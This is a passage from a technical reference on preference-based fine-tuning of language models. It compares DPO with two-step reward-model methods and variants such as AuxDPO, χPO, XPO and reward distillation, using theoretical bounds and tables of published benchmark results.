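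A finite dataset needs one correction for each response it contains, or 2n in total. The practical loss is

−(1/n) Σ_i log σ(r̂(x_i,w_i) − r̂(x_i,l_i) + δ(x_i,w_i) − δ(x_i,l_i)) + λ·‖g‖²,

where r̂ is the implicit reward, g is the average of δ·∇log π_ref over the 2n responses, and λ controls how strictly the condition holds. This version has a difficulty that the theorem avoids. Language models usually have far more weights than a dataset has responses, as Gopalan and colleagues note. The 2n gradients may then be linearly independent, in which case the only corrections that make g zero are themselves zero. With a very large λ, AuxDPO would become ordinary DPO. Any benefit would have to come from a smaller λ that lets the corrections violate the condition, and the theorem does not cover that case.

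In experiments, AuxDPO nevertheless did much better than DPO. Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They trained it either on preferences built from the benchmark's questions or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
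| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPOP, another variant of DPO | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

They also tested whether three models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, gave preferred responses higher scores than rejected ones. AuxDPO beat DPO in every setting, though IPO beat AuxDPO for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro. The reported comparisons don't include the two-step method, so they can't show whether AuxDPO recovers that method's performance. They also don't isolate misspecification as the cause of DPO's worse results.

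### The case for the direct method

A wrong reward class hurts the two-step method permanently. Nika and colleagues assume that some linear reward is within ε of r* for every prompt and response, but that r* itself is not linear. In the notation of their earlier theorems, they state that with high probability

two-step plain gap ≤ D + O(Λ_R·√(d_R/n)) + 2ε

DPO plain gap ≤ D + O(Λ_P·d_P/(βn)) + min{2ε, O(β·KL(π_θ ‖ π*))},

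where π_θ is the best log-linear policy. No number of comparisons removes 2ε from the two-step bound. Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can do better by letting β shrink like 1/√n, since the terms d_P/(βn) and β·KL(π_θ ‖ π*) then both tend to zero if the KL divergence stays bounded.

KL(π_θ ‖ π*) usually grows without bound as β falls. The optimal policy π* then puts almost no probability on inferior responses, and the log-probability of a response that scores 1 below the best falls roughly like −1/β. Because the policy weights have length at most B, every log-linear policy gives each response a probability of at least exp(−2B) divided by the number of responses. The KL divergence must therefore grow like 1/β. By the earlier formula for J, the regularised gap of π_θ is exactly β times this divergence, so the gap levels off at a positive value.

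The proof also wrongly reuses the bound for a correct model class, where DPO's policy approaches π_θ. With a wrong class, the policy approaches the projection that Gopalan and colleagues describe, which depends on the comparison counts. In their example, with 90% of comparisons between middle and worst, DPO at β = 0.1 gives the middle response 99.8% of the time, so its plain gap is about 1. Reducing β further does not help, although the policy class contains policies that almost always give the best response. The two-step proof has the same weakness, since the estimated reward also approaches a projection rather than the linear reward closest to r*.

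The argument for DPO is sound when the policy class contains π*, because the KL divergence is then zero and DPO has no permanent error, while the two-step method may have one. This is the third case in the table by Shi and colleagues. Nika and colleagues assume at the start of their analysis that the policy class contains π*, although their proof allows π* to lie outside it. DPO is safer when developers trust the policy class more than the reward class, but reducing β cannot make up for a policy class that is too weak.

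### Is the equivalence conditional?

Yang and colleagues propose a different condition, one that concerns the reference policy and not the model classes. Their theorem states that DPO and the two-step method optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every comparison in the dataset,

log(π_ref(w|x)/π_ref(l|x)) > −(r*(x,w) − r*(x,l))/β,

where w is the response people prefer and l the other one. This condition holds exactly when π* gives w more often than l. The opening section of this reference explained why the DPO derivation does not need it, and the proof shows where the argument goes wrong.

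To prove that the condition is necessary, Yang and colleagues take a pair that violates it and modify π* to favour w slightly more. They calculate that this change lowers the DPO loss and conclude that π* cannot minimise it. But they count only the comparisons that w won. Under the Bradley-Terry model, l sometimes wins, and the change raises the loss on those comparisons.

Suppose the true reward difference is 1, so w wins 73% of the time, and the modification raises the implicit reward difference from 1 to 1.5. If w always won, the modification would lower the average loss from 0.313 to 0.201. When we include the 27% of comparisons that l wins, it instead raises the average loss from 0.582 to 0.605, because π* minimises that loss.

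The necessity proof therefore depends on giving each pair one fixed winner, and it never uses the assumption that the condition is violated. The same calculation would lower the loss for a pair that satisfies the condition. This contradicts the other half of the theorem, which uses Bradley-Terry probabilities for the labels and in which π* minimises the DPO loss. The methods agree when labels are noisy and the policy class is unrestricted, whether or not the condition holds. If each pair has one fixed winner, DPO pushes the implicit reward difference towards infinity in either case, which is the problem of near-certain preferences from the previous section.

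Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at β = 0.1. The average of (r*(x,w) − r*(x,l))/β was 0.20, while the log-ratio under π_ref had a standard deviation of about 47, so the test mostly measures whether the reference policy gives the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. An average of 0.20 implies a reward difference of 0.02, at which people would prefer w only 50.5% of the time, so the scores are probably not on the scale that Bradley-Terry requires.

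The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the KL-regularised objective that rewards the policy for favouring preferred responses. In one test, the reference model was first fine-tuned on rejected responses from 20% of the data. CPO then had a length-controlled win rate of 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.2% for DPO. Because the added term changes the optimal policy, CPO's higher win rate is evidence that a KL penalty towards a bad reference policy is a poor objective, and the two-step method uses the same penalty.

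## Can a direct method regain the guarantees?

Earlier sections described three changes to the DPO loss that restore guarantees plain DPO lacks. HyPO restores a limit on the KL divergence, IPO keeps implicit rewards finite when a preference looks certain, and AuxDPO compensates for a weak policy class. None of them gives DPO single-policy coverage, which guarantees that the learned policy does about as well as any policy the data cover. The two-step method obtains this guarantee from pessimism, but only with an uncertainty estimate that nobody can compute faithfully for a large network. Huang and colleagues obtain it for a direct method by replacing that estimate with a stronger penalty.

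### A penalty that tracks coverage

Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), adds the χ² divergence to the KL penalty. For one prompt, this divergence is

½·E_ref[(π(a)/π_ref(a) − 1)²] = ½·(C^π − 1),

where C^π is the coverage coefficient from the earlier section on policies. The penalty therefore grows in direct proportion to how badly the data cover π. KL divergence grows much more slowly. If a policy gives a response 10% of the time and π_ref gives it once in a million, that response adds about 1.2 to the KL divergence and 5,000 to the χ² divergence.

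χPO maximises expected reward minus β times the sum of the two divergences. The derivation then follows DPO's. The optimal policy π satisfies

r*(x,a) = β·φ(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + (a term that depends only on x), where φ(z) = z + log z.

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

L_χPO(π) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ(clip[β·φ(π(w_i|x_i)/π_ref(w_i|x_i)) − β·φ(π(l_i|x_i)/π_ref(l_i|x_i))]).

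The clip function keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, where rewards range from 0 to R. The only other change from DPO is that φ(z) replaces log z. The KL term stays because a pure χ² penalty can give a response zero probability, and the formula for the reward then fails. The weight on the KL term hardly matters, since Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for φ(z) = z + c·log z with any 0 < c ≤ 1.

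Under the new penalty, the optimal policy gives any response at most 1 + R/β times as often as π_ref does. For the Gibbs policy, the limit is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. In the three-response example from the opening section, the Gibbs policy at β = 0.1 gives the best response 99% of the time, while the χPO optimum gives it 79% of the time. At β = 0.5, the figures are 53% and 34%. χPO therefore stays much closer to π_ref than DPO does at the same β.

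### The single-policy guarantee

The theorem assumes that both responses in each comparison come from π_ref, that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, and that training minimises the loss exactly. The policy class must contain the optimum under the new penalty, which is not the Gibbs policy. Implicit rewards, now defined with φ, must differ by at most V between any two responses to the same prompt. Then, for a class of N policies, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all comparators π simultaneously, the plain gap between π and the learned policy is at most a constant times

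V·e^(2R)·√(C^π·log(N/δ)/n) + β·C^π + V²·e^(4R)·log(N/δ)/(βn).

The bound does not involve the coverage of the learned policy. The second term is the loss from staying near π_ref, and the third is the remaining loss from overrated responses. A suitable β makes both terms as small as the first, so the bound is of order √(C^π/n).

The suitable β depends on C^π for the comparator one hopes to match, and developers don't know C^π in advance. If they choose β without knowing it, the bound has a factor of C^π instead of √(C^π), which makes it ten times larger when C^π = 100. Huang and colleagues show that if the policy class comes from a bounded reward class, a single β gives the √(C^π) rate for all comparators, but they know of no way to find it from the data.

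The requirement on V limits the probability ratios of every policy in the class, but it doesn't assume away the problem, because the optimum for χPO already satisfies a limit of this kind. Developers can therefore exclude policies that violate the limit without losing that optimum. The same exclusion could remove DPO's optimum, which can have ratios close to exp(R/β).

For language models, the guarantee is weaker than it may look. The factor of e^(2R) in the gap becomes a factor of e^(4R) in the number of comparisons needed, which is about 485 million at R = 5. Coverage is also measured by probability ratios, and Huang and colleagues say that their technique cannot exploit features that responses share. C^π can be enormous for a policy far from π_ref, as the earlier section showed, so the theorem does not ensure that χPO can match such a policy, though it does protect against bad policies.

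Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no method can have this kind of guarantee. Huang and colleagues study general preferences, where the target is the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any opponent. They construct two problems in which the data cover that policy with a coefficient of at most 2, yet every method has an expected shortfall of at least 1/8 on at least one of them, at any sample size. This is because judging a policy's worst case also requires data about its opponents. Their iterative version of χPO requires the data to cover an approximately best reply to every policy, and it starts by fitting an explicit preference model.

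### Why the stronger penalty is enough

In the proof, the penalty removes the unknown coverage coefficient. Let r̂ be the implicit reward of the learned policy π̂, and let ε² be the mean squared error of r̂ in reward differences over pairs from π_ref. The regression argument for explicit rewards bounds ε² by a term of order 1/n.

As with DPO, the learned policy is the exact maximiser of the penalised objective for its own implicit reward. Its gap therefore splits into reward errors and penalties, as it did for the two-step method. The dangerous part is the amount by which r̂ overestimates the learned policy's responses, which is at most about √(C^π̂)·ε. But the objective also subtracts β/2 times C^π̂, and

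√(C^π̂)·ε − (β/2)·C^π̂ ≤ ε²/(2β)

for every value of C^π̂. If the policy moves to badly covered responses, the possible overestimate grows like the square root of the coefficient, while the penalty grows like the coefficient itself.

A KL penalty can be too small to offset an overestimated reward. Suppose r̂ is too high by 1 on a response that π_ref gives once in a million, and exact elsewhere. The mean squared error is then about one millionth, so its square root ε is about 0.001. For a policy that always gives this response, C^π is a million, and the bound √(C^π)·ε equals the true overestimate of 1. At β = 0.01, the KL penalty for this policy is 0.14, while the χ² penalty is about 5,000.

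### Can tuning β rescue DPO?

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. For n = 100 comparisons, π_ref produces a safe response 50% of the time, an ordinary one 49% of the time, and each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time. The reward class contains only two functions, which both assign a reward of ½ to the safe response and 0 to the ordinary one. One function assigns 1 to the first rare response and 0 to the second, and the other swaps these two values.

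With probability 13%, neither rare response appears in the data. The two reward functions then fit equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. The next table shows the resulting shortfall in true reward, compared with always giving the safe response.

| β | DPO, share of overrated response | DPO, shortfall | χPO, share of overrated response | χPO, shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
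| 0.2 | 10% | 0.084 | 2% | 0.107 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.299 | 3% | 0.033 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.498 | 5% | 0.026 |

At β = 0.1, DPO also makes every response in the data less likely than it is under π_ref. DPO lowers the probability of the safe response from 50% to 40%, while χPO raises it to 93%.

In this example, DPO with β = 1/log n has a shortfall of about 1/√n, the rate that the theorem gives for χPO, so the example alone doesn't prove that DPO fails at every β. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to cover all values of β, but adding a second kind of prompt is enough to show the problem. Suppose half the prompts have two equally common responses whose true rewards differ by 1/log n. If β is at least 1/(2·log n), DPO gives the worse response at least 12% of the time and loses at least 0.12/log n on these prompts. If β is smaller, DPO loses about ¼ or more on the original prompts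 when it has the wrong reward. So no single β gives a shortfall smaller than order 1/log n. As n rises from 100 to a million, 1/log n falls only from 0.22 to 0.07, while 1/√n falls from 0.1 to 0.001.

The two-step method with a KL penalty and the same reward class returns the same policy, so it fails in the same way. Huang and colleagues also analyse a two-step method with the χ² penalty, which has a similar guarantee that does not depend on V. The improvement therefore comes from the new penalty, which either method can use.

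### Summaries at different strengths of penalty

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation dataset, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
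| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

In the standard setting, with β = 0.05 and one pass, χPO and DPO perform too similarly to tell apart. χPO does much better when training continues for longer or β is smaller, and its policy stays closer to π_ref in KL divergence. Some of this follows from the design, because χPO adds a second penalty at the same β. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates long training and a badly chosen β, but not that a well-tuned χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

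### Adding a fine-tuning term to DPO

In 2024, Zhihan Liu and co-authors and Shicong Cen and co-authors proposed a simpler source of pessimism, which keeps the DPO loss and adds a supervised fine-tuning term:

L_DPO(π) − αβ·E_ref[log π(a|x)].

The extra term, which equals αβ·KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant, encourages the policy to keep giving the responses that π_ref gives. In the earlier example where annotators compare a with b but never see c, the term breaks the tie among DPO's minimisers in favour of π_ref, so c's probability stays at 1%.

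The connection with pessimism comes from a game. Suppose one player chooses a policy to maximise

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + L(r)/α,

and an opponent chooses r to minimise it. The opponent looks for a reward that fits the comparisons and makes the policy look bad relative to π_ref. This is a soft version of the worst-case search by Zhan and colleagues. Now let the opponent choose first. The best policy is then the Gibbs policy for r, and the first three terms equal β·log Z − E_ref[r]. By the Gibbs formula, this is −β times the average under π_ref of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)). Multiplying by α gives the loss above, apart from a constant. The pessimistic search has become one minimisation over policies.

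Letting the opponent choose first is harmless if the reward class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, as the class of linear rewards does. The single-policy guarantees for the fine-tuning term rely on this kind of convexity, and Huang and colleagues point out that the policy classes of real language models don't have it.

They also prove that the guarantee fails without it, as their four-response example shows. The two reward functions differ only by swapping the rare responses, which π_ref gives equally often. The fine-tuning term therefore has the same value for both corresponding policies and cannot favour either, whatever α is. The class lacks the only cautious reward, which is the average of the two. If the class included it, this average would fit the data equally well and have the smallest fine-tuning loss. At β = 0.1, the resulting policy would give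 the safe response 97% of the time and have a shortfall of only 0.003.

The worst-case guarantee no longer applies, but the fine-tuning term can still help. It discourages the policy from abandoning the responses of π_ref, and a large neural network may be able to represent cautious rewards that are missing from a class of two functions.

### Bringing back uncertainty estimates or rewards

Xiong and colleagues carry their own pessimistic reward over to DPO. Write Γ(x,a) for the uncertainty penalty that their Option II subtracts from each response's estimated reward. The learned policy should be the Gibbs policy for r̂ − Γ, so the reward estimate equals the implicit reward plus Γ, apart from a shift. Substituting this into the reward loss gives their Proposition 1, a DPO loss with an uncertainty margin. The quantity inside σ becomes

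(implicit reward of w) − (implicit reward of l) + Γ(x,w) − Γ(x,l).

Suppose people prefer w to l 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and Γ is 0.6 for w and 0.1 for l. The implicit reward then needs to be only 0.5 higher for w than for l. If the policy class consists of the Gibbs policies for all linear rewards minus Γ, minimising this loss gives the same weights and the same pessimistic policy as the two-step method. The regularised gap therefore has the same bound, which depends only on the comparator's coverage.

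This guarantee does not extend to a general policy class. The loss evaluates Γ only for responses in the dataset, so the margin for a against b gives no information about c, the response that most needs the penalty. Developers would have to build Γ into the policy for every response it can give. They would also need to compute Γ for a neural network, which χPO avoids.

Fisch and colleagues, in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, take a different route and bring back the reward step. They first fit an explicit reward and then train the policy to minimise the average of

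[(r̂(x,a) − r̂(x,b)) − (implicit reward of a − implicit reward of b)]².

If the pairs cover every response and the policy class is unrestricted, the minimiser is the Gibbs policy for r̂. The method then has the same guarantee as the two-step method with that reward, including any benefit from a reward class that is bounded or easier to learn. The policy step is still ordinary regression, not reinforcement learning. Bounded explicit rewards also prevent DPO's drift towards certainty when every label for a pair favours the same response.

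Distillation pairs need no human labels, so developers could generate new responses and score them. If they use only the pairs in the preference dataset, the probability of c remains undetermined, even though the explicit reward scores c. Fisch and colleagues also use a family of reward models to guard against errors in any one of them. Huang and colleagues group this approach to pessimism with the fine-tuning methods and raise the same objection about convexity.

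### Exploring with new labels

If developers can collect labels during training, they can find out how good the uncovered responses are. Running DPO repeatedly on fresh responses doesn't guarantee that they will. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can fail on a prompt with just two responses. For β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds has a regularised gap of at least 1/8. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. Both responses in each comparison come from the current policy, and the reference policy rarely gives the better response, so the learner may never sample it.

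Their method, XPO, compares one response from the current policy with one response ã from π_ref in each round. It then minimises, over all comparisons so far,

L_DPO(π) + α·(average of log π(ã_i|x_i)).

This is the fine-tuning term with its sign reversed. It lowers the probability of responses that π_ref gives, which moves probability to other responses. In the example with a, b and c, the new term favours the policy in the class that gives c most often. Annotators then compare c with responses from π_ref, and the DPO term corrects the policy if c is bad.

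The bonus has a precise interpretation. If the implicit reward is accurate apart from a shift, then

β·log Z = r*(x,ã) − β·log(π(ã|x)/π_ref(ã|x)),

where β·log Z is the best value of the regularised objective for that prompt. Giving ã a lower probability therefore corresponds to a higher estimate of what the best policy can achieve.

XPO also needs no convexity, which Huang and colleagues find surprising given the failure of the fine-tuning term. The game above explains why XPO doesn't need it. An optimistic learner chooses both the policy and the reward to maximise the objective, with a penalty for rewards that fit the comparisons badly. Two maximisations can be done in either order, whereas exchanging a maximum and a minimum needs extra conditions.

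The sample-complexity theorem assumes that the policy class contains π* and that |log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x))| is at most V/β for every policy. It replaces coverage by π_ref with coverability, C_cov. This is the smallest C for which some distribution gives every response at least 1/C times as often as any policy in the class does. The distribution can be different from π_ref, and nobody has to know it. With two possible responses, C_cov is at most 2, however rarely π_ref gives one of them. For rewards between 0 and R, after T rounds the best policy found has a regularised gap of at most order

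(V + R)·e^(2R)·√(C_cov·log(N·T/δ)/T),

up to a factor of log T. The bound has no factor of exp(1/β), so Xie and colleagues can let β shrink as T grows and also obtain a bound on the plain gap. It does keep the exponential in R that SE-POPO was designed to remove. For long texts, C_cov could also be enormous unless the policies in the class give similar responses.

With XPO, developers need validation data as well as new labels, to pick the best policy from all the rounds. The theorem's value of α depends on C_cov, which is unknown in practice. The bonus makes the loss non-convex even for log-linear policies, and Xie and colleagues expect training to become harder as β falls.

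Xie and colleagues tested XPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three rounds of training. XPO had a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO, and scored 27.2 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 24.9. They warn that different random seeds can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, so these results don't establish an improvement.

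### Changing the target instead

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from a different assumption. It supposes that an ideal language model π* exists and that people prefer a to b with probability

σ(β·log π*(a|x) − β·log π*(b|x)).

(The paper writes γ for β here and uses β for an additional KL penalty, called λ below.) This assumption implies that people prefer whichever response the ideal model gives more often. Under Bradley-Terry, it is equivalent to π* being the Gibbs policy with a uniform reference policy. The assumption is strong for text, because the preferences must also account for everything that π_ref usually supplies, such as grammar.

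The paper derives three objectives from this assumption:

- *Preference maximum likelihood* is the DPO loss without the π_ref terms.
- *Preference distillation* fits an explicit reward and then trains the policy to predict the same win probabilities as that reward.
- *Reverse KL* fits an explicit reward and then maximises E_π[r̂] plus β times the entropy of π, which measures how varied the responses are.

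In practice, each objective also includes the penalty λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref), but the theorems set λ to zero. They bound KL(π* ‖ π̂), averaged over prompts. For the first two objectives, the bound is of order

C_P·log(N_P/δ)/(β²n),

and for reverse KL it is of order

log(N_P/δ)/n + C_R·log(N_R/δ)/(β²n),

where N_P and N_R are the sizes of the policy and reward classes. The coefficients C_P and C_R measure how much larger the squared reward error can be on the responses of π* than on the data. The data therefore need to represent π*, but not every policy that training might return.

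The proof of the 1/n rate for preference maximum likelihood also gives DPO a 1/n bound, under the corresponding realisability and boundedness assumptions, so the rate is not an advantage over DPO. The proof uses only the error in β·log(π̂(a|x)/π̂(b|x)), and DPO has the same error relative to its own target because the π_ref terms cancel.

The constants hidden in these bounds grow exponentially with how far a response's log-probability can deviate from the average for its prompt. Log-probabilities of long texts can easily differ by 100, and e^100 is about 10^43. The regularised gap also uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(π̂ ‖ π*), and converting between the two directions introduces another exponential factor.

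The bound for reverse KL is consistent with the earlier argument that rewards may be easier to learn than policies. If log(N_P/δ) is 1,000, log(N_R/δ) is 10, both coverage coefficients are 100 and β = 1, the bounds are proportional to 100,000/n for preference maximum likelihood and 2,000/n for reverse KL. *Beyond RLHF* presents this gap as a theoretical explanation for why the two-step method often beats DPO. But a larger upper bound doesn't prove that a method does worse. The lower bound by Shi and colleagues is better evidence, although it applies to an artificial task.

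The paper tested each objective on TL;DR summaries alongside the most similar existing method. One of these existing methods, REBEL, uses a squared loss to fit implicit reward differences to explicit ones. GPT-4 compared the generated summaries with human-written ones.

| Method | Explicit reward | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters | Win rate, 6.9 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | No | 47.3% | 55.6% |
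| Preference maximum likelihood | No | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| REBEL | Yes | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| Preference distillation | Yes | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Two-step method | Yes | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Reverse KL | Yes | 73.0% | 84.0% |

Each new objective beats its counterpart by 1 to 3.4 points, while the methods with an explicit reward lead the others by more than 20 points. Preference maximum likelihood also has half the KL divergence from π_ref that DPO has. But preference maximum likelihood, like HyPO, includes a KL penalty on the model's own responses, so this test can't distinguish the effect of the new target from that of the penalty.

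### The shape of the loss

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses many direct methods together, describing each by its loss function, the base policy it divides probabilities by, and any regulariser. DPO and IPO both use π_ref as the base policy but have different losses. Some other methods drop the base policy. Early stopping also fits the framework, because it limits how far the model's weights can move and so shrinks the policy class.

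Their bound on the learned policy depends on the data's coverage and the curvature of the loss. Curvature matters because training controls the loss, while the quality of the policy depends on the log-probability ratios. If a loss has curvature of at least κ everywhere and the class contains its minimiser, an average loss within ε of the minimum implies a mean squared error of at most 2ε/κ in those ratios. The squared loss of IPO has constant curvature. The curvature of DPO's logistic loss is about 38 times smaller at an implicit reward difference of 5 than at 0, so lopsided comparisons are a problem for the policy too, because the same excess loss permits an error about six times as large.

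In a small summarisation experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that IPO's loss outperformed DPO's, and that removing π_ref from the loss made the policy slightly but consistently worse. The second result gives some reason to doubt preference maximum likelihood, which also removes π_ref but adds a KL penalty in its place.

Their framework compares each method with its own benchmark policy, because offline methods cannot in general reach the best policy available to online ones. For DPO under Bradley-Terry, the benchmark is the Gibbs policy. The bound grows with the square root of the excess loss. According to *Beyond RLHF*, this gives a rate of 1/√n, whereas that paper's own proof gives 1/n. A loss with more curvature improves the constants but adds no information about responses missing from the data.

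### The repairs side by side

The table lists what each method adds to DPO and what its guarantee requires beyond exact training.

| Method | Change to DPO | Guarantee | Added requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| χPO | Replaces log z by z + log z | Plain gap of order 1/√n with single-policy coverage | Class contains the new optimum; bounded implicit rewards; suitable β |
| Fine-tuning term | Raises the probability of reference responses | Single-policy coverage | Convexity, which real language models lack |
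| Uncertainty margin | Adds a difference in uncertainty to each comparison | Same bound as the pessimistic two-step method with linear rewards | Uncertainty estimate for every possible response |
| Reward distillation | Fits implicit reward differences to explicit ones | Same as the two-step method with that reward | Reward model; pairs that cover the policy's responses |
| HyPO | Adds a KL penalty on the model's own responses | Coverage needed only within a KL limit | Sampling during training |
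| IPO | Uses a squared loss | Finite implicit rewards even for one-sided labels | Different target policy |
| AuxDPO | Adds a correction for each response | Near-best policy in a weak class, with unlimited comparisons | Large β; corrections that satisfy a gradient condition |
| XPO | Lowers the probability of reference responses | Regularised gap of order 1/√T without coverage by π_ref | New labels; small coverability; harder optimisation |
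| Preference maximum likelihood | Removes π_ref from the loss | KL error of order 1/n, as for DPO | Preferences that follow the ideal model's probabilities; bounded log-probabilities |

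## Do measured results bear the theory out?

DPO did better than PPO in the first measured comparison, the film-review test by Rafailov and colleagues. PPO did worse even when it used the true reward, so the test couldn't show whether estimating a reward separately helps.

Later results mostly showed the opposite. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which two-step methods that train on newly generated responses beat purely offline ones. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) also found that methods do better when they sample from the current model and lower the probability of some responses, although it notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether fresh samples matter.

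Many of these comparisons change several things at once. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* compared offline DPO with online PPO, so the methods differed in their loss, the responses they trained on and their use of a reward model. Testing whether a separate reward estimate helps requires keeping the loss and the labels the same.

The over-optimisation curves described earlier support a different claim, that errors on poorly covered responses hurt both methods. DPO over-optimised even without a separate reward model.

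### One loss and one set of labels

Swamy and colleagues start from the equivalence derived earlier, that both methods return the same policy if the reward class matches the class of implicit rewards. Their version with a reference policy also assumes that the trained class contains the policies with the highest likelihood among all possible policies. This assumption fails if each pair has one label and the labels contain no cycles, which is the problem of near-certain preferences described earlier. Measuring implicit rewards relative to π_ref from the start, as in the earlier derivation, makes the assumption unnecessary.

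*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* trains Pythia models on the TL;DR summarisation data, using the DPO loss in every run. The offline run trains on about 93,000 human comparisons. The other runs fit a reward model to the same comparisons, generate 25 responses to each prompt, rank them with the reward model, and apply the DPO loss to the best and worst. The paper calls this online DPO, but annotators provide no new labels, so it is a two-step method with DPO in place of PPO. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

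| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one pass through the data | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Two-step, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Two-step, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The fairest comparison is between one pass of DPO and the two-step run from the fine-tuned model, because both start from the same model and take the same number of gradient steps. The two-step run leads by about 6 points at each size. With 600 test prompts, the standard error of a single run's win rate is about 2 points, and the table averages three seeds, so the lead is probably real.

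The runs that start from the DPO model are harder to interpret because they also use the DPO model as their reference policy. With exact training and the same reward in both rounds, this would produce the Gibbs policy for β/2 instead of β. Part of the improvement from 49.7% to 59.3% may therefore come from a weaker penalty.

The paper's offline and online runs differ in more than their training data, although the paper describes the data as the only difference. According to its appendix, the online runs also multiply the network's outputs by 10 before converting them into probabilities, to match their low sampling temperature. The same β therefore does not impose the same penalty in both.

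The 6-point lead is consistent with the equivalence theorem, because networks of equal size need not express the same rewards or learn them equally easily. The reward model and the policy have nearly the same number of weights, but the reward model maps a whole response to one number, while the policy's implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens.

### Five explanations for the lead

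*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* states in its main text that controlled experiments rule out five of the six explanations it considers, but the evidence does not fully support this claim.

Swamy and colleagues argue against the hypothesis that fresh responses are valuable in themselves, but they do not test it experimentally. They argue that the reward model's labels depend only on the comparisons and the starting model, both of which DPO also uses, so the labels cannot contain additional information about human preferences. They also prove a related result about SPIN, which treats human-written responses as preferred and the model's own responses as rejected. In a simplified version of SPIN, the model's own responses contribute nothing to the expected gradient, which equals that of ordinary fine-tuning.

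The information argument limits what any method can learn from a dataset, but it doesn't determine how well a particular method uses that data. In the four-response example by Zhu and colleagues, the raw and pessimistic reward estimates lead to very different policies, although both use the same comparisons.

Song and colleagues' coverage argument is that DPO fails to stay near the reference policy. The paper replies that adding a KL penalty to DPO does not close the gap completely, that SimPO, a direct method without a reference policy, does well on several benchmarks, and that the offline and online runs use the same regulariser. The last reply is weak because the DPO loss controls the policy only on its training responses, which differ between the runs. The responses in the human comparisons came from many different policies, whereas the two-step run trains on responses from π_ref itself,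 as Song and colleagues' theorems assume.

The two-step method may be easier to optimise. Because all runs use the same loss, the paper tests a refined version of this idea, that extra samples make a good solution easier to find even if they add no information. Adding prompts from the fine-tuning data nearly tripled the training set for the two-step run, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. This is good evidence against the refined version.

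To test whether reward models make better use of varied data, the paper replaced the human comparisons with a narrower dataset, in which the fine-tuned model wrote both responses and GPT-4o chose between them. The next table compares the results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the comparisons | DPO | Two-step from the fine-tuned model | Two-step from the DPO model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
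| Many policies, human labels | 49.7% | 56.1% | 59.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, GPT-4o labels | 56.8% | 58.8% | 65.2% |

The paper emphasises that the two-step run from the DPO model still leads by 8.4 points, but the lead in the fairer comparison shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. The paper calls this unsurprising, since the two-step run now only relabels responses from the same model. Most of the two-step method's advantage disappears once DPO also trains on responses from π_ref. This supports the coverage theory, though not conclusively, because the labels changed from human to GPT-4o judgements at the same time.

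The paper did not refute the explanation that reward models generalise better to new responses, according to its appendix. It compared three kinds of reward by the probability they gave to held-out labels, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Sum of token log-probabilities, without π_ref | 0.567 | 0.598 |
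| Explicit reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

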